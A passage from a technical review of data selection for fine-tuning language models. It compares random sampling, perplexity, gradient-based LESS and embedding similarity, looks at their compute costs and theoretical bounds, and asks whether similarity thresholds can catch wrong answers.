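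Fine-tuning has a similar null result. In the DS2 experiments, selecting the examples farthest from their neighbours did no better than random selection. DEITA's rule, which only excludes candidates that are too close to an earlier choice, did better than random selection when quality was held constant. Selecting the most isolated examples goes further by favouring unusual ones, which may be garbled or off-topic. In the shop's pool, this method would probably choose Salmon first.

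## The view that random samples, perplexity or gradients serve as well or better

Choosing the most isolated examples did no better than choosing at random, and sceptics expect the same of most selection methods. A random sample needs no scoring and covers the pool in proportion, so a filter is only worth using if it improves results enough to justify its compute. Sceptics also care about how an example changes the model during training, and doubt that the cosine similarity between two texts measures this. They expect perplexity and gradients, which come from a language model's own predictions, to measure it better than embeddings do.

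### Whether selection repays its compute

Most early studies compared methods at equal amounts of training data and left out the cost of choosing it. Yin and Rush (2024), in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, gave each method a single compute budget $K$ for selection and training together:

$$C_{\text{train}}(S) + \sum_{x \in D} C_{\text{score}}(x) \le K$$

Here $S$ is the selected set and $D$ is the whole pool. The sum includes every example the method rejects, so a score that takes more compute leaves less for training.

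They fine-tuned more than 600 models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on 2.5% to 100% of a pool of about 270,000 examples. The target tasks were MMLU, BBH and IFEval. Besides random selection, they tested four methods. BM25, a search-engine formula, ranks candidates by the words they share with the queries. A sentence encoder with 220 million parameters ranks them by cosine similarity. The perplexity method keeps the examples with the highest or middle perplexity, depending on the task. LESS compares gradients.

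The table gives the compute needed to score the pool when a 7-billion-parameter model computes the perplexities and gradients. The last column divides that figure by the compute needed to train the model once on the whole pool, about $4.5 \times 10^{18}$ operations by the paper's figures.

| Method | Operations | Share of one training pass |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | $1 \times 10^{8}$ | almost nothing |
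| Small sentence encoder | $4.4 \times 10^{16}$ | 1% |
| Perplexity | $1.53 \times 10^{18}$ | 34% |
| LESS | $8.27 \times 10^{18}$ | 184% |

Selecting data with LESS takes more compute than training on everything. For models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, BM25 and the small encoder gave better results than perplexity and LESS with the same total compute. Perplexity and LESS did better only when a 7-billion-parameter model selected data for one with 70 billion. Yin and Rush estimate that perplexity is worth the extra compute once the trained model is about 5 times as large as the selecting model, and gradients once it is about 10 times as large. LESS did best when only training compute was counted. Developers can reuse the gradients for other tasks, but on MMLU with the smallest model, LESS beat BM25 and the small encoder only once its gradients were used for 20 tasks.

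These results favour embeddings over perplexity and gradients only when the embeddings come from a small encoder. RDS+ usually runs the whole pool through a model with billions of parameters, which takes about as much compute as calculating perplexity. BM25 also selected much the same examples as the encoder, so a developer might get most of the benefit by counting shared words. I expect that to work less well for the shop, because messages with the same meaning, such as "Where is my parcel?" and "My order hasn't turned up", can share only the word "my".

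### Random samples as a rival

Diddee and Ippolito (2024), in *Chasing Random*, tested whether selection methods keep their advantage when the set-up changes. They studied four general-purpose methods, which have no target task: keeping the examples that GPT-3.5 grades highest, keeping the longest responses, IFD, and DEITA, which combines quality grades with a similarity threshold. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples from each of four datasets, in more than 60 configurations, and compared the results on four benchmarks with those from several random draws.

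No method consistently beat random selection across the benchmarks. DEITA did so on AlpacaEval alone, though its lead shrank by nearly 15% when the budget grew from 5,000 to 10,000 examples. Results from small trials were also poor predictors of results from larger ones. On Dolly, a set of 15,000 examples written by people, the IFD method was the best at 5,000 examples and the worst at 10,000. Scores on AlpacaEval and IFEval were at best weakly correlated, although both are meant to measure how well a model follows instructions.

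The cost of selecting data was hard to justify on small datasets. Renting hardware to fine-tune on all 52,000 examples of the Alpaca dataset cost $15.60, while selecting from it cost $33.80 with DEITA and $111.15 with the IFD method. On a dataset almost four times as large, DEITA cost $130, less than the $216 for full training.

As a control, Diddee and Ippolito also drew random samples from only the examples that no method had selected. In most tests, models trained on these samples did worse than all the others, including those trained on ordinary random samples. The methods therefore do seem to find better examples than average, but an ordinary random sample already contains some of them, and adding more doesn't reliably help.

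In *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) used larger pools. They selected 10,000 examples from OpenHermes 2.5, which has over a million examples from 16 sources, and from WildChat, which has about 440,000 English conversations between users and ChatGPT. They fine-tuned two models on the examples chosen by six methods and on five random samples. One of the methods, DiverseEvol, uses embeddings to repeatedly add the examples farthest from those already selected. The table gives averages over tests of reasoning, mathematics, programming, knowledge and instruction following.

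| Model and pool | Five random samples | LESS | DiverseEvol | Best of the six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, OpenHermes | 51.6 to 54.0 | 50.8 | 53.5 | 53.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, WildChat | 52.8 to 54.4 | 53.5 | 52.1 | 54.6 |
| Qwen2 7B, OpenHermes | 57.0 to 59.3 | 55.5 | 59.6 | 59.6 |
| Qwen2 7B, WildChat | 58.5 to 59.6 | 53.8 | 59.7 | 60.5 |

Six methods, each tested with two models and two pools, gave 24 results. Five were above the best random sample and ten were below the worst. This is stronger evidence than the significance tests in the same paper, which gave p-values between 0.30 and 0.92. Those tests seem to pool the scores from all the benchmarks, which range from about 30 to over 80, and that spread would hide a gain of one or two points.

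LESS needs a query set, and Xia, Yu and colleagues gave it 1,000 random examples from the pool because they wanted a general assistant. This put LESS at an unusual disadvantage, since selecting data that resembles a random sample of the pool amounts to random sampling. The study is therefore good evidence about selection without a target, but it provides little evidence about RDS+ or other methods that start from a target.

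The researchers sorted the pool into clusters and used token length to choose examples from each. Llama 3 then scored 56.2 with OpenHermes and 55.5 with WildChat, above every random sample and all six other methods. With Qwen2, the same rule scored within the range of the random samples. Shu and colleagues also found that taking the longest responses beat their embedding methods on one pool, so embedding results may reflect length in studies that don't control for it.

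### Perplexity as a predictor

Ivison and colleagues found that selecting for high or middle perplexity did worse than random selection. There is better evidence for low perplexity. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained 1,070 models from 12 base models, using ten datasets for chat, programming, mathematics and older language tasks. Most runs used 1,000 examples. Datasets on which the base model had lower perplexity tended to bring larger gains on 12 benchmarks, and perplexity predicted the gains better than the embedding similarity between a dataset and a benchmark did.

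Their explanation is that a model learns more easily from text close to what it already knows. But the ten datasets differ in many ways besides perplexity, including the style of their answers, and any of these could produce the correlation. Mathematics data helped most on mathematics and code data on programming, as we would expect if similarity to the target matters. The study also compared whole datasets, whereas a filter has to rank examples within one pool.

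An experiment by Zhang and colleagues gives more direct evidence of cause and effect. They collected solutions to reasoning problems from several models, removed those with wrong answers, and kept the solution to each problem that the model to be trained assigned the highest probability. Llama 3.1 8B scored 4.7 points higher on average when trained on these solutions than on the dataset's original ones. It also scored 2.7 points higher than when trained on solutions from Llama 3.1 405B, the strongest model that supplied any, and 9.8 points higher than when trained on three times as many solutions chosen at random.

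This doesn't conflict with the poor results for perplexity in Ivison and colleagues' tests, because Zhang and colleagues keep every prompt and choose among its responses, while a perplexity filter on a whole pool also chooses the prompts. The shop could use their method to choose among several agents' answers to the same question, but not to remove Salmon, because the method never discards a prompt.

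### How LESS compares gradients

The case for gradients starts from what a training step does. Training on an example $z$ moves the parameters $\theta$ a small distance $\eta$ against the gradient of that example's loss. For a query $z'$, the loss then changes by approximately

$$\ell(z';\theta_{\text{new}}) - \ell(z';\theta) \approx -\eta\,\nabla\ell(z';\theta)\cdot\nabla\ell(z;\theta)$$

Suppose the query's gradient is (1,2) and the step size is 0.01. A candidate with gradient (2,1) has a dot product of 4 with the query's gradient, so training on it lowers the query's loss by about 0.04. A candidate with gradient (−2,1) has a dot product of 0 and leaves the loss unchanged. One with gradient (−2,−1) has a dot product of −4 and raises the loss by about 0.04. An embedding might place all three equally close to the query.

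Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, built a selection method on this approximation:

1. Train the model on a random 5% of the pool for four passes, and save a copy after each. This step uses LoRA, which freezes the model and trains small added matrices instead, with less than 2% as many parameters.
2. With each saved copy, compute the parameter update that every candidate would cause.
3. Compress each update to 8,192 numbers.
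4. Compute and compress the gradients of the queries, and compare them with the candidates' updates.
5. Train on the 5% of candidates with the highest scores.

The score for a candidate and a query is

$$\text{Inf}(z,z') = \sum_{i=1}^{4} \bar{\eta}_i \cos\big(\nabla\ell(z';\theta_i),\ \Gamma(z;\theta_i)\big)$$

where $\theta_i$ is the $i$-th saved copy and $\bar{\eta}_i$ the average step size in that pass. $\Gamma$ is the update made by Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales each entry of the gradient in light of earlier ones. The formula uses a cosine because short responses have larger gradients, so a plain dot product would mostly select short responses, and this made results markedly worse.

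Step 3 compresses each update by multiplying it by a large matrix of random 1s and −1s. For two updates $a$ and $b$ and one random column $r$, the product $(a \cdot r)(b \cdot r)$ equals $a \cdot b$ on average. Averaging over 8,192 columns gives a value close to $a \cdot b$, so the compressed vectors have nearly the same cosines as the full ones.

Given a Bengali question about a passage, both BM25 and an embedding method based on hidden states selected Bengali examples of other tasks, such as filling in missing words or detecting hate speech. LESS selected an English example of the same task, in which the answer had to come from a passage.

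Xia, Malladi and colleagues selected 5% of a pool of about 270,000 examples to train Llama 2 7B.

| Training data | MMLU | TyDiQA | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 5% | 46.5 | 52.7 | 38.9 |
| BM25 | 47.6 | 52.7 | 39.8 |
| Hidden-state similarity | 45.0 | 46.8 | 36.7 |
| LESS | 50.2 | 56.2 | 41.5 |
| Whole pool | 51.6 | 54.0 | 43.2 |

Hidden-state similarity did worse than random selection on all three tasks, which is among the worst results for embeddings in the literature. The method used only the last token's hidden state. Ivison and colleagues later found that weighting all the tokens improves results by only one point, so this choice explains at most a small part of the gap. The doubly greedy selection rule may also have hurt performance.

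LESS takes a lot of compute. Calculating a gradient requires a backward pass through the model as well as a forward one, which roughly triples the compute, and LESS does this for every candidate at four saved copies of the model. Calculating the gradients for this pool took 48 hours on one GPU, whereas comparing them with the queries took less than a minute. Skipping the first step and using gradients from the original Llama 2 lowered the average over the three tasks from 49.3 to 46.2, close to the 46.0 for random selection.

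The method also misses repeats because it scores each candidate separately. Password and a repeat of Password would both get high scores, as if the second taught as much as the first.

Gradients can also rank examples without a target. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, train five sets of LoRA matrices on GPT-2, a small, old model. They prefer examples on which the five sets agree and whose gradients shrink between the first and second passes, a sign that the model is learning them. In 19 of 24 comparisons, larger models trained on the selected 5% to 15% of the data matched or beat those trained on random samples and on data selected by a filter that uses IFD. The experiments included no embedding method, so they support using gradients from a small model but don't show that embeddings are worse.

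### Ten distance bands

If examples are useful because they are close to the queries, models should get steadily worse as their training examples get more distant. Nayak and colleagues tested this with a pool of about 198,000 examples from the Tülu 2 collection. Their targets were BBH, GSM8K, TyDiQA, the programming benchmark HumanEval and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They represented the examples in three ways, using RDS+, the small sentence encoder GTR and LESS gradients.

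For each representation and task, they ordered the whole pool by the round-robin rule and divided it into ten bands. They took the first 500 examples from each band, trained Llama 2 7B on them, and measured the model's loss on the queries and its score on the test. They then computed the Spearman correlation between the band's rank and each result. For loss, this coefficient is 1 if the loss rises with each band farther from the queries, and about 0 if there is no trend.

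Only the LESS bands showed a strong correlation with query loss on every task. They also correlated with the test score on four of the five tasks. For RDS+ and the encoder, the correlations were weak and inconsistent, and the farthest band gave the lowest loss on BBH with RDS+ and on MMLU-Pro with the encoder.

This is a serious problem for the claim that cosine similarity between text embeddings measures usefulness. But in the closest band, the encoder's examples led to better test scores than LESS's on four of the five tasks, despite a much higher query loss.

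The loss depends on the probability of every word in a reference answer, while a test usually checks only whether the final answer is right. A model can therefore have a high loss when it solves a problem in different words from the reference, or a low loss when it follows the reference closely but gets the final answer wrong. Xia, Malladi and colleagues had warned that a lower loss doesn't always mean a better score. LESS selects examples to lower the loss, which partly explains its success at predicting loss.

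Nayak and colleagues then split the closest band into ten narrower ones. LESS distance still predicted the loss, but the test scores hardly differed. Among roughly 20,000 examples near the queries, it didn't matter much which 500 the model trained on.

### Larger budgets and other picking rules

The next experiments used the closest 500, 1,000, 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 examples, with three runs for each size. LESS had the lowest query loss on all five tasks. RDS+ and the encoder sometimes had a higher loss than random selection, mostly at the larger sizes.

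The test scores were more mixed. LESS did best on BBH, TyDiQA and MMLU-Pro. RDS+ did best on GSM8K at every budget, and on HumanEval it scored about the same as random selection. Random selection often scored lower than the targeted methods at 500 examples but caught up as the budget grew, and on TyDiQA and MMLU-Pro it matched or beat many of them.

These runs also suggest that part of the encoder's lead in the closest band may have been luck. The first 500 examples of that band should be the ones round-robin selects for a budget of 500, yet LESS was clearly ahead on three tasks across the repeated runs.

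Nayak and colleagues compared selection rules by keeping the LESS gradients and changing only the rule. Round-robin tended to do best at small budgets. At larger budgets, two rules based on optimal transport (their own looser version and the density-weighted rule from *TSDS*) did better. The doubly greedy rule was behind on three of the five tasks.

Four newer models gave similar results for query loss. Test scores were less closely related to distance for models already trained on very large amounts of text. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3 4B scored higher with no fine-tuning than with any selected set.

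Gradients from much smaller models also worked in some cases. Data selected for Llama 2 7B using gradients from SmolLM, which has 135 million parameters, matched or beat randomly selected data on all five tasks, and sometimes beat data selected with Llama's own gradients. Data selected using gradients from Pythia, which has 160 million parameters, was no better than random on several tasks. Nobody yet knows how to tell in advance which small model will work.

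### What the bounds prove

Nayak and colleagues also offer two theorems. The first is the bound used earlier in support of target similarity, which limits the test loss by the distance between the selected examples and the queries, plus several other terms. One of those, $\varepsilon$, covers the uncertainty from small samples. With $B$ selected examples, a query set $Q$ and a test set $T$, it is

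$$\varepsilon = \left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{B}} + \frac{2}{\sqrt{|Q|}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{|T|}}\right)\sqrt{\frac{2}{c'}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}$$

where $c'$ is any number below $\sqrt{2}$ and the bound holds with probability at least $1-2\delta$. Real query sets make this term large. GSM8K has 8 queries and 1,319 test questions. With 500 selected examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the bracket is 0.78 and the square root is at least 2.05, so $\varepsilon$ is about 1.6. If losses run from 0 to 1, the theorem then guarantees only that the loss is below some number greater than 1.6.

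The theorem also requires at least a constant times $(1/\delta)^{d+2}$ queries, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. For vectors with 8,192 entries and $\delta = 0.05$, that is $20^{8194}$ times the constant. The loss must be bounded and symmetric, have the form $|y - f(x)|^q$, and obey the triangle inequality. Language models train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right word. Cross-entropy does not have that form or obey the triangle inequality.

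The second theorem limits how much the best possible selection can gain over a random sample. Let $S^*$ be the $B$ examples whose distribution is closest to the queries, $D$ the whole pool and $\Delta$ the largest distance between any two examples. Then, with probability at least $1-2\delta$,

$$L_T(\text{random}) - L_T(S^*) \le C\left(C_d\,\Delta\,B^{-1/d} + \Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2B}} + W_1(D,Q) + W_1(S^*,Q)\right)$$

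Here $L_T$ is the loss on the test set, $W_1$ is again the Wasserstein distance, and $C$ and $C_d$ are constants. The proof first shows that the distance between two training sets limits how much their test losses can differ. It then measures the distance from the random sample to $S^*$ by way of the pool and the queries. The first two terms are the distance from the random sample to the pool, and they shrink as $B$ grows.

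This fits the finding that random selection catches up at larger budgets, but hardly explains it. With 8,192 dimensions, going from 500 to 10,000 examples lowers $B^{-1/d}$ by only 0.04%. If the vectors varied in only ten directions, the drop would be 26%. Nayak and colleagues point out that the effective dimension may be much lower than 8,192. The distance between pool and queries, $W_1(D,Q)$, doesn't shrink as the budget grows, so the bound allows for selection to help at any budget.

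Language models also violate the proof's assumption that the training loss is strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. The proof needs this so that similar datasets lead to similar parameters. A neural network's loss has many low points, and two passes of fine-tuning may not reach any of them.

The theorem also assumes that examples that lie close together have similar gradients. This is nearly true by construction when the vectors are gradients, but sceptics deny it for text embeddings. Kazdan and colleagues found that for small models, a page and its reworded version can have gradients as different as those of two unrelated pages. The theorem can't be used to defend embeddings against gradients, because it assumes the point in dispute.

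### Why the results conflict

Nayak and colleagues themselves provide the best reply to the sceptics. They repeated their experiments with 200,000 examples from Dolci Instruct, a newer collection with more mathematics, code and multilingual data. LESS still predicted query loss, but RDS+ and the encoder matched or beat its test scores on BBH, HumanEval and GSM8K. LESS kept a consistent lead only on TyDiQA, and no picking rule was best overall. The advantage of gradients on the first pool was therefore partly due to the pool itself.

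Another reply is that the sceptical studies searched smaller pools, none with more than about a million examples. The study with the largest of these pools gave its selection methods no target to match. Ivison and colleagues searched 5.8 million examples, and RDS+ beat balanced random selection at every budget they tested. Most of the difference probably comes from the size of the pool rather than the budget. With a budget of 10,000 examples per task, the lead of RDS+ more than doubled when the pool grew from 200,000 examples to its full size.

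Pool size can't explain the whole disagreement, because Ivison and colleagues also ran LESS on the smaller pool, which Nayak and colleagues later reused with the same base model. Ivison's team found RDS+ ahead by 2.2 points on average, while Nayak's team found LESS ahead on three of five tasks. The choice of tasks could account for much of the difference. Nayak's team left out AlpacaEval because its automatic judge was too expensive, and AlpacaEval and GSM8K were the two tasks on which RDS+ gained most over random selection in the full pool. Both teams found RDS+ strong on GSM8K.

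Length is harder to rule out as an explanation. On the Tülu 2 pool, LESS selected shorter examples than RDS+ and the encoder did on every task, and Nayak and colleagues suspect that longer examples helped the embedding methods at larger budgets. If so, part of their performance came from long answers, which a developer can find without embeddings.

An experiment to settle the matter would score one pool of several million examples with RDS+, a small encoder, BM25 and gradients from a small model. The compute required is no longer an obstacle. By the usual rule of thumb, RDS+ with a 7-billion-parameter model needs about 14 billion operations per token. Gradients from four saved copies of a 135-million-parameter model need about 3.2 billion, not counting the initial training. All methods should use the same selection rule, at budgets of both 10,000 and several hundred thousand examples, and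 the tests should include open-ended requests as well as questions with fixed answers. Each selected set would need two random sets for comparison, one balanced across sources and one with the same distribution of lengths. If the length-matched sets did as well as RDS+, little would remain of the case for embeddings. If RDS+ beat them and the small-model gradients did no better than RDS+, there would be little reason to compute gradients.

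## Whether embedding similarity can tell right answers from wrong ones

The Jacket example has passed every similarity check so far. Its answer fits the question and resembles good support answers, and its only error is giving 90 days instead of the shop's 30. Whether a similarity filter could catch this error depends on what cosine similarity measures. Encoders learn to place related texts close together, and a statement and its denial are closely related.

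*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (Kersting, Castelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from US federal regulations, using the SONAR encoder. The original sentence is more than 40 words long and begins with a statement that extra funding "may be available" for a grant programme. Changing this to "may not be available" gave a cosine of 0.98 with the original, higher than the 0.96 for the harmless rewording "may very well be available". The denial adds one word and the rewording adds two, so we would expect this order if the cosine mostly follows how much of the wording changed.

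### An audit of similarity thresholds

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, found the same pattern with more sentences, in a test designed to separate wording from meaning. Frias paired each of 20 short instructions and hypotheses with four variants. Two variants agreed with the original, one in similar words and one in different words, and the other two contradicted it in the same two ways. Frias scored the 80 pairs with nine encoder set-ups.

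The measure was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen pair of one kind scores higher than a randomly chosen pair of another kind. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Pairs that should score higher | Pairs that should score lower | AUROC across the nine set-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Similar wording | Different wording, same relation in meaning | 0.975 to 1.000 |
| Agreement | Contradiction, with equally similar wording | 0.440 to 0.815 |
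| Agreement in different words | Contradiction in similar words | 0.000 to 0.040 |

The last row is the most relevant to real data, because people usually contradict a sentence by changing a word or two and restate it by changing most of them. In 13 of 18 tests of this kind, every contradiction scored higher than every agreement. The middle row is more encouraging, because the two best encoders could often tell a reversal from a paraphrase when both stayed equally close to the original wording (AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90).

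Frias also audited a check in working software that was meant to flag rewritten instructions whose meaning had changed. It flagged a rewrite when its cosine similarity to the original fell below 0.60. It caught none of 56 rewrites that broke the meaning, and the lowest cosine among them was 0.832. Changing "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug" in a clinical instruction gave a cosine of 0.9608. On separately written test instructions, the AUROC was 0.442 for negations and even lower for rewrites that weakened "must" to "should" (0.125) and for changed quantities or units (0.067).

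Thresholds in common software usually did little better than guessing. Frias applied five of them, from 0.30 to 0.95, to all nine set-ups and both kinds of text. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on agreeing and contradicting pairs, had a median of 0.525 and a maximum of 0.700, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A tool for removing redundant documents, at its standard threshold of 0.95, dropped the contradicting document in 20% to 90% of cases. This weakens the argument that mistakenly removing documents as repeats does little harm, since the removed document may be the only correct one.

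The audit used only ten pairs per combination, labeled by one person, and covered only short software and clinical instructions, so the figures for each encoder are rough. Chance is a less likely explanation for the failure of the 0.60 threshold, because all 56 rewrites scored well above it.

### Right and wrong answers to the same question

Filtering responses requires comparing whole answers, which vary more than single instructions. *Testing the Validity of Embedding-Based Similarity and Clustering for Handwritten Physics Solutions* (Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer, 2026) compared 992 solutions to four problems from a thermodynamics exam. A language model transcribed the handwriting in five styles, from literal copies to structured descriptions, without marking the work. The researchers embedded every version in nine ways and tested whether solutions with similar embeddings had received similar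 marks from human graders.

Answers with more similar embeddings had received closer marks, but the relationship was weak. The best Spearman correlation was 0.198 for the structured descriptions and 0.142 for literal copies. Even the most similar pairs differed in marks almost as much as random pairs did. A perfect measure of meaning would not reach a correlation of 1, because two students can both get half marks for entirely different mistakes, but 0.198 is still too low to grade answers by similarity.

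Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer tested correctness more directly in a smaller experiment. They wrote five correct statements about the work done by a Carnot engine, an idealised heat engine, each in a different style. They then made three flawed versions of each statement, keeping the wording close and using the same three physical errors each time. After they subtracted the average embedding, the statements formed five groups in the plot, each with one correct statement and its three flawed versions. Grouping by meaning would have put the correct statements together, or those with the same error. The experiment used one encoder and 20 invented statements, but the pattern agrees with Frias's results.

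### Which noise does the most harm

Telling right answers from wrong ones would matter little if wrong answers were a minor problem in training data. In *AIM*, a 2026 AAAI conference paper, Li, Zheng and colleagues compared three kinds of noise: wrong answers, off-topic examples and corrupted text. They trained Llama 3 8B on increasing amounts of each and tested its commonsense reasoning. They used both LoRA and representation fine-tuning (ReFT), which freezes the model and trains small modules that alter its hidden states.

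Wrong answers harmed ReFT more than off-topic or corrupted examples did. They also harmed ReFT more than LoRA, while the other two kinds of noise harmed both methods about equally. ReFT may be unusually sensitive to wrong answers, so this experiment alone can't show whether they are also the most harmful in other kinds of fine-tuning. But the label-flipping experiments described in the introduction, which didn't use ReFT, also found that wrong outputs usually did more harm than typing errors.

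A similarity filter may therefore remove the less harmful noise and keep the worst, as the shop's threshold did when it removed Salmon and kept Jacket. Similarity can still reveal some wrong answers, such as Parcel's, which doesn't fit its prompt. Errors that stay on topic are harder to detect, and fluent language models produce many of them.

### Why thresholds do not transfer

A similarity threshold that works in one project may fail in another, even for faults that similarity can detect. One reason is that even unrelated texts can have high cosine similarities, as they did in the transport papers. Researchers describe such embeddings as lying in a narrow cone.

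Tonmoy, Hoque and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion Embedding*, found a more extreme case while matching sounds with captions. Their encoder, a 2-billion-parameter model, normally expects text in a chat format. The average cosine between two captions was 0.946 without that format and between 0.61 and 0.64 with it. The same encoder can therefore need quite different thresholds for the same kind of text, depending on how the developer formats the input.

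In the same project, the captions "a woman gives a speech" and "a man gives a speech" had a cosine similarity of 0.976. Tonmoy and colleagues concluded that they could treat captions as equivalent only above about 0.98. Other projects remove duplicates at thresholds of 0.9 and 0.95, which would have merged these two captions.

Encoders also score similarity on different scales. Talukder, Alam and Azim (2026), in *An Approach for Embedding-Guided Function Reuse Detection in Embedded C Software*, looked for interchangeable code among 184 functions that control hardware. For each of eight encoders, they looked for the highest threshold that kept every pair that passed a set of compatibility rules. These thresholds ranged from 0.528 for MPNet to 0.915 for E5-small. E5-small gave most unrelated pairs a similarity of about 0.85, which would count as a strong match for several of the other encoders.

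These exact values should be read with some caution. Talukder and colleagues say the number of surviving pairs rises at first as the threshold rises, but by their formula it can only stay level or fall. The formula would then set each threshold at the similarity of the least similar pair that passes the rules, so one unusual pair could change the threshold a lot. The difference between encoders is still too large to ignore.

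Changing the collection and the task can affect the cutoff as much as changing the encoder. Kersting and colleagues used SONAR for both tasks, but needed a cosine similarity cutoff of 0.80 to check answers against federal regulations and 0.58 to find new material in a library of books.

### Calibrating on labelled pairs

A developer can avoid borrowed thresholds by labelling some pairs from the pool, as *GoodPoint* did. For removing repeats, the procedure could be:

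1. Divide the pairs into bands of similarity and sample from each. A plain random sample would contain almost nothing but unrelated pairs.
2. Ask people whether dropping one text from each pair would lose anything.
3. Add pairs that share their wording but disagree, such as a 30-day and a 90-day answer, and pairs that agree in different words.
4. Estimate how many removals would be right at each threshold, weighting every band by its size in the pool.
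5. Test the chosen threshold on new pairs from different writers, and repeat the procedure after any change of encoder or input format.

Suppose the shop labels 40 pairs from each of three bands.

| Similarity | Pairs in the pool | True repeats among the 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or more | 300 | 38 |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 900 | 30 |
| 0.85 to 0.90 | 2,500 | 14 |

At a threshold of 0.95, about 95% of the flagged pairs are true repeats. At 0.90, the estimate is (0.95 × 300 + 0.75 × 900) / 1,200 = 80%. Pooling the labelled pairs would give 68 out of 80, or 85%, which is too high because it ignores the larger size of the second band. At 0.85, only about half are true repeats. If the shop wants at least 90% of flagged pairs to be true repeats, it should choose 0.95.

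Step 5 matters because calibration can fit one group of writers too closely. Frias tried to fix the meaning check with a formula that combined cosine similarity with the share of words in common. The formula's balanced accuracy was 0.750 on the pairs used to fit it but 0.533 on text from a separate writing session.

Step 3 shows whether any threshold can work. In Frias's test, the best thresholds for pairs with similar wording and pairs with different wording typically differed by 0.26, so a single threshold can't be best for both. If the 30-day and 90-day answers score as high as true repeats, the shop needs another check, such as a rule against merging texts that contain different numbers.

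### When training makes the cosine arbitrary

Calibration assumes that an encoder's cosine similarities reflect something stable about the texts. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) prove that cosine similarities lack this stability in some simple recommender models. These models learn a vector for every user and every item, and use the dot product of the two to predict how much the user will like the item.

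If two items have the vectors (1,1) and (1,−1), and a user has (6,2), the user's predicted scores are 8 and 4, and the cosine between the items is 0. Multiplying each item's first entry by 3 and dividing the user's by 3 changes the items to (3,1) and (3,−1) and the user to (2,2). The predictions are still 8 and 4, but the cosine between the items is now 0.8. Dividing the items' original first entries by 3 and multiplying the user's by 3 would make the cosine −0.8. All three versions make the same predictions, so they fit the training data equally well.

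In general, if the rows of $A$ and $B$ hold the two sets of vectors and $D$ is a diagonal matrix of scaling factors, then

$$(AD)(D^{-1}B^{\top}) = AB^{\top}$$

Whether training removes this freedom depends on regularisation, the penalty that discourages large parameters. If the penalty applies only to the product $AB^{\top}$, every scaling is equally good. Steck and colleagues show that one of these scalings of a full-sized model gives every pair of different items a cosine of 0. If the penalty applies to the users' and items' vectors separately, training has a single solution apart from rotations, which don't affect cosines. This solution doesn't necessarily give the most meaningful similarities.

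Steck and colleagues expect deep networks to have the same problem or a worse one, but their proofs cover only linear models. Bouhsine (*In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, 2026) replies that the problem disappears when training itself keeps every vector at length 1, as it does for many sentence encoders. Rescaling some entries would usually break this constraint by changing the lengths.

The proof has a gap because some rescalings preserve length. For example, rescaling can turn the unit vectors (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) into (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5), which also have length 1, and raise their cosine from 0 to 0.5. Such exceptions should disappear with many varied texts. A more direct reason to trust sentence encoders on this point is that their training loss is computed from the cosines, so an arbitrary change in the cosines would change the loss.

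Bouhsine concedes that the problem remains when vectors are normalised only after training. This applies to averaged hidden states, including those in RDS+, because language models are trained to predict tokens rather than to produce useful cosines. The last layer can be rescaled in much the same way as the recommender. In many models, doubling one entry of every final hidden state and halving the matching column of the output matrix would change the cosines but not the predictions. Still, RDS+ beat random selection by a wide margin in Ivison and colleagues' tests, so the scaling that training happens to produce can be good enough for ranking.

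### Order, outside labels and better encoders

Part of this criticism doesn't apply to rankings, which need only the order of the scores. If an encoder squeezes all its cosines into the range from 0.8 to 1 without changing their order, a query's 100 closest candidates stay the same. The narrow cone therefore doesn't harm round-robin selection, which compares candidates only within one query. It can still harm methods that compare scores across queries or use fixed thresholds to remove repeats. Whitening can spread the scores out, but a wider range doesn't make a false answer score lower than a true one. Kersting's funding example and the last row of Frias's table show errors in the order itself.

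Embedding similarity doesn't have to detect wrong answers if something else does. Pang and colleagues used a language model's ratings to judge quality and used neighbours in embedding space only to correct those ratings. This approach is still weak at catching an answer that nearly matches a correct one but has one false number.

Li and colleagues use verified examples in a different way. People check a small set of answers, and the researchers train a ReFT module on them. For each example, they record the vector $v$ of changes that the module makes to the model's hidden states. They find the few directions that account for 90% of the variation among the verified examples, then measure how much of a candidate's vector lies outside those directions:

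$$\text{score} = \frac{\|v_{\text{outside}}\|}{\|v\|}$$

If the verified vectors all lay along the first axis, a candidate with $v = (4,3)$ would score 3/5 = 0.6. The full method computes this score separately for early, middle and late layers and takes a weighted average. Low scores suggest good data. The researchers replaced a quarter of the training answers with plausible wrong ones and trained models on the examples with the lowest scores. On commonsense tests, Llama 3.2 3B scored 7.7 points higher than with random selection, and Llama 2 7B 8.7 points higher. Gains on arithmetic were 1.9 to 3.7 points across three models. The experiments didn't include a filter based on text embeddings, but they suggest that hidden states contain some evidence of wrong answers when verified examples are available for comparison.

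Another possibility is to train the encoder to give more weight to facts than to style. In *Focus On Facts*, Adeola (2026) built a set of 83,263 triplets, each with an original text, a rewrite that keeps the facts but changes the style, and a near-copy with one altered fact, such as "beryllium" in place of "magnesium". An existing encoder with 80 million parameters scored the faithful rewrite as more similar to the original than the near-copy in only 0.42% of the test cases. Adeola fine-tuned it to score the faithful rewrite higher, which raised the figure to 29.37%.

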